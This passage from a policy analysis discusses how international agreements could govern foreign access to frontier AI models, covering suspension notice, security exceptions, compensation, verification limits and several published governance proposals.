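> 3. The Party may submit its evidence in confidence to panel members with security clearance.
> 4. A Party may not use this Article to gain a commercial advantage or a concession on an unrelated matter.
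> 5. A Party that relies on this Article must still give the notice and reasons that the suspension clause requires.

Without paragraph 5, a government could invoke security to avoid the suspension clause. Paragraph 4 addresses the buyers' fear of coercion, but a panel would struggle to prove a government's motive.

On the June facts, the United States could have cited the danger of cyberattacks. A panel would have found it harder to decide whether cutting off every foreign user was plausibly related to a flaw that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers little they could not get from other models. The United States might have won, because the wording leaves it so much freedom, but it would still have had to show its evidence to someone outside the administration.

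### Disputes, compensation and exit

Ordinary arbitration is too slow for a cut-off that lasts 18 days, so members could appoint a standing referee who must give an opinion within a week. The opinion would probably be advisory, because a producer is unlikely to let a referee order it to restore a model it considers dangerous. Foreign customers would have trouble challenging a cut-off in American courts, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general statute on judicial review, and only Congress could change that.

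Refunds would do little to deter a producer from suspending service. If customers in a buyer state pay $120 million a year for a model, the refund for an 18-day suspension would be about $5.9 million. A factory that had to stop work could lose more than its share of that refund. Compensation for actual losses would be fairer, but a finance ministry would resist an open-ended bill. The producer might instead offer computing time or priority in the next delivery of chips.

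A buyer could also suspend its own commitments when it loses access. If Malaysia had agreed to check chip exports in return for access to American models, it could stop checking until that access was restored. This remedy needs no tribunal, but it weakens controls just when the producer fears a leak. Buyers would do better to withhold something unrelated to that risk, such as tariff cuts.

Exit terms limit how long members can rely on an agreement's other promises. The United States, Mexico and Canada can each leave their trade agreement on six months' notice. If an AI agreement used the same period, a buyer could count on only six months of protection. Members could extend that protection for existing contracts, perhaps to a year, to give companies time to move. A departing buyer should also have to keep protecting any weights and test results it has received. Otherwise, a hostile government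 could join, collect them and leave.

### Published proposals

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that buyers negotiate standing assurances like those governments use to secure energy and defence equipment. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, remedies and a right to purchase a fallback. Buyers could negotiate in coalitions and use other strengths, such as Europe's position in chipmaking equipment.

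Woodward and Rogoyski's own example of satellite navigation counts against relying on such assurances. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. If promises about GPS did not satisfy Europe, promises about a private company's model may not either. Woodward and Rogoyski address this by advising buyers to pair assurances with at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight model that they can run at home. Buyers need these alternatives as well as the assurances, because ten days' notice is nearly useless to a hospital that has not tested another system.

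*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies states rather than companies. National regulators would supervise their own developers, and the organisation would check whether each state's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. Enforcing these bans could itself be a condition of certification, which would reverse the usual difficulty of collective enforcement because states would have to coordinate to avoid punishing a rule-breaker.

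A customs officer probably couldn't tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues reply that regulators find it nearly impossible to inspect products with global supply chains unless they can rely on one another's standards. Under their scheme, the officer would mainly check which state the car came from, and that state would have to police its own suppliers. This works better for a car from a small uncertified country than for goods from China, because banning Chinese goods would cost members so much that they might certify China too easily.

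The organisation could also become a tool for excluding rivals. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues would give board seats to states with and without frontier developers, and offer monitoring as a service to states that cannot afford their own. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the scheme. These founders would write the first standards, so states that join later might still see the scheme as belonging to the founders. Certification also sets the conditions a state must meet to trade, but gives it no remedy if a producer withdraws a model after the state has met them.

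Belfield proposes four linked institutions. States would regulate frontier training at home, and an international agency would check their rules and promote wider access to the technology. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only states that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. Fourth, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a joint public–private project. The joint project would do the most to solve the buyers' problem, because allies would be partners in the project instead of customers. But if every copy of the weights were kept in the United States, the US government could still cut off its partners' access.

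The plan assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power from a concentrated industry. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive nuclear product. He concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case, and the short lead of closed models over Chinese open-weight ones makes this a practical concern. In response, he proposes building the institutions in steps over years or decades. Domestic reporting rules and security standards would be useful even if the chip agreement never followed.

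Hurel's 2026 proposal is more modest. She wants governments and developers to publish what qualifies someone as a trusted partner, give those they exclude some recourse, and limit access by time and purpose. She acknowledges that standards bodies work slowly, so she would start with basic disclosure rules and a shared vocabulary and leave formal standards for later. Hurel argues that developers, who now negotiate alone, could resist pressure more easily if they had a common standard to defend, though a government could still ignore the published criteria. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. An AI developer could make the same promise, but it would probably have to obey the order while the case was pending.

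### Terms that depend on missing verification

Several of these designs need checks that nobody can yet perform reliably. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' reports of training compute, without an independent technical way to confirm them. Chips that securely count their own operations would help. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator could access them through the chip's firmware.

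Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, a treaty signed in 2027 could not rely on it before the early 2030s. Ansari also fears that chip manufacturing will become less concentrated in the meantime, leaving fewer governments able to insist on the hardware.

| Term | What members can check now | What is missing |
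|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Developers' reports, cloud billing records and electricity use | Secure metering on the chip |
| Ban on certain training runs | Whether a cooperative data centre is training AI | Proof of what it trained, and tests against deliberate disguise |
| Automatic limit on a chip's use | Contract terms and inspections | Hardware that enforces the limit and resists tampering |
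| Deletion of weights on exit | A signed statement and an inspection of known servers | Proof that no other copy exists |

The second row shows what current methods can and cannot do. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to hide their work. The software also cannot distinguish a medical model from a weapons model.

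Rules requiring notice, written reasons, expiry dates and exempt accounts need none of this technology, because a buyer knows within minutes whether it has lost access to a model and within days whether it has been told why. Negotiators could adopt these rules first and make stricter limits on training conditional on the necessary equipment becoming available later. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because hardware that resists all tampering may be unattainable.

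### One flaw in four states

Suppose a developer in state A runs a model on its own servers. Hospitals and power companies in states B and C, which have an agreement with A, use the model every day. State D is outside the agreement, but some of its companies get access through a reseller in C. Officials in A then discover that certain prompts make the model write working attack code.

| | Common external rule | Separate rules with an origin test | Shared list with national licences |
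|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Everyone whom the joint authority has not exempted | Users in D, and users in B and C who cannot prove that they belong there | All foreign users without a licence |
| Who is told | B and C, before the decision | Providers, and the officials in B and C who certify origin | The developer first, B and C afterwards |
| Where access leaks | Through the member with the weakest customer checks | Through qualifying companies in C that resell to D | Through members that are slower to adopt the control |
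| How access returns | By one joint decision | Customer by customer, as proof arrives | When A grants licences or lifts its control |

Under the common rule, A has to persuade B and C before it can suspend the model. They insist on keeping their hospitals connected but agree to cut off everyone else. The decision takes until Sunday, and by then three governments know about the flaw. C's reseller holds an approval that is valid throughout the group, so if C's officials missed the customers in D, every supplier will miss them. A would probably demand the power to act alone for the first few days, when the rule matters most, and the common rule would then look much like a national one during that time.

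The origin test works badly for this flaw. Because A has promised to serve B's own users, a criminal gang in B passes the test, just as a hospital does. But a factory in B with a parent company in D fails it, even though it only uses the model to schedule deliveries. A can keep its promise and leave the gang connected, or invoke the security exception and cut off B as well. Origin tests are better suited to lasting restrictions on outsiders than to a flaw that is dangerous whoever the user is.

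With national licences, A can cut off access within an hour. The hospital in B loses the model at the same moment as the companies in D. Any developer in C that sells a similar model can keep serving D until C adopts its own control, which might take months. A decides when to restore access, and B cannot speed up that decision.

This third design is closest to what the United States did in June, and it requires the least from A. Adding the suspension clause would remove much of the harm to B and C without a joint authority. Their hospitals would stay connected under supervision, A would notify their governments within 24 hours, and A would need a new justification to continue the suspension after two weeks. B and C would still have no vote, and the leak through C's own developer would remain unless C agreed to impose matching controls quickly.

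### Why a producer might bind itself

A producer can earn more from its customers if they are less afraid of losing access. Ignoring other differences, the most extra that a buyer should pay for a foreign model over a safer alternative is:

extra value of the model − chance of a cut-off × loss if it happens

Suppose an American model is worth €10 million a year more to a French bank than an open-weight one. The bank sees a 10 per cent chance each year of a sudden cut-off that would cost it €40 million, so it would pay up to €6 million a year extra for the American model. If notice and a supervised transition reduced the loss to €10 million, and the chance of a cut-off stayed the same, it would pay up to €9 million extra. The US government would have given up only its freedom to cut off access without warning, and the developer could charge up to €3 million a year more.

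The Trump administration has accepted similar reasoning about chips. Reiners notes that it relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because denying the chips would have given the market to Huawei. The US government also guards against dependence on any one supplier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

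A producer might also get help in return. Allied testers can find flaws that its own testers miss, and allied governments can enforce chip controls that it cannot enforce alone. These benefits depend on continued goodwill, so they give the producer a reason to both make a promise and keep it.

But uncertainty about access also gives the supplier influence. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership on AI. Washington would have had less to offer if the Emirates had already been guaranteed access. Reiners thinks the United States wants allies to be loyal to its technology while it keeps the right to exploit their dependence. He reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, recently dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive and did not discuss why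 Europe wants it.

Officials also have personal reasons to keep their discretion. They will be blamed if an attacker uses the flaw during a ten-day consultation with allies, whereas most complaints about unnecessarily cutting off a foreign hospital will come from people who cannot vote in their country. An emergency procedure reduces this problem but encourages officials to call every case an emergency. A producer may also hesitate to bind itself if its rival does not, although a promise made only to allies would leave it free to restrict that rival.

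Buyers will offer little for a promise that the next administration can drop, which gives the current one less reason to make it. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months before a new administration abandoned it. Congress could make such a promise more durable by writing the duties of notice and explanation into the Export Control Reform Act. A later Congress could repeal them, but it would have to do so publicly, which would give buyers warning.
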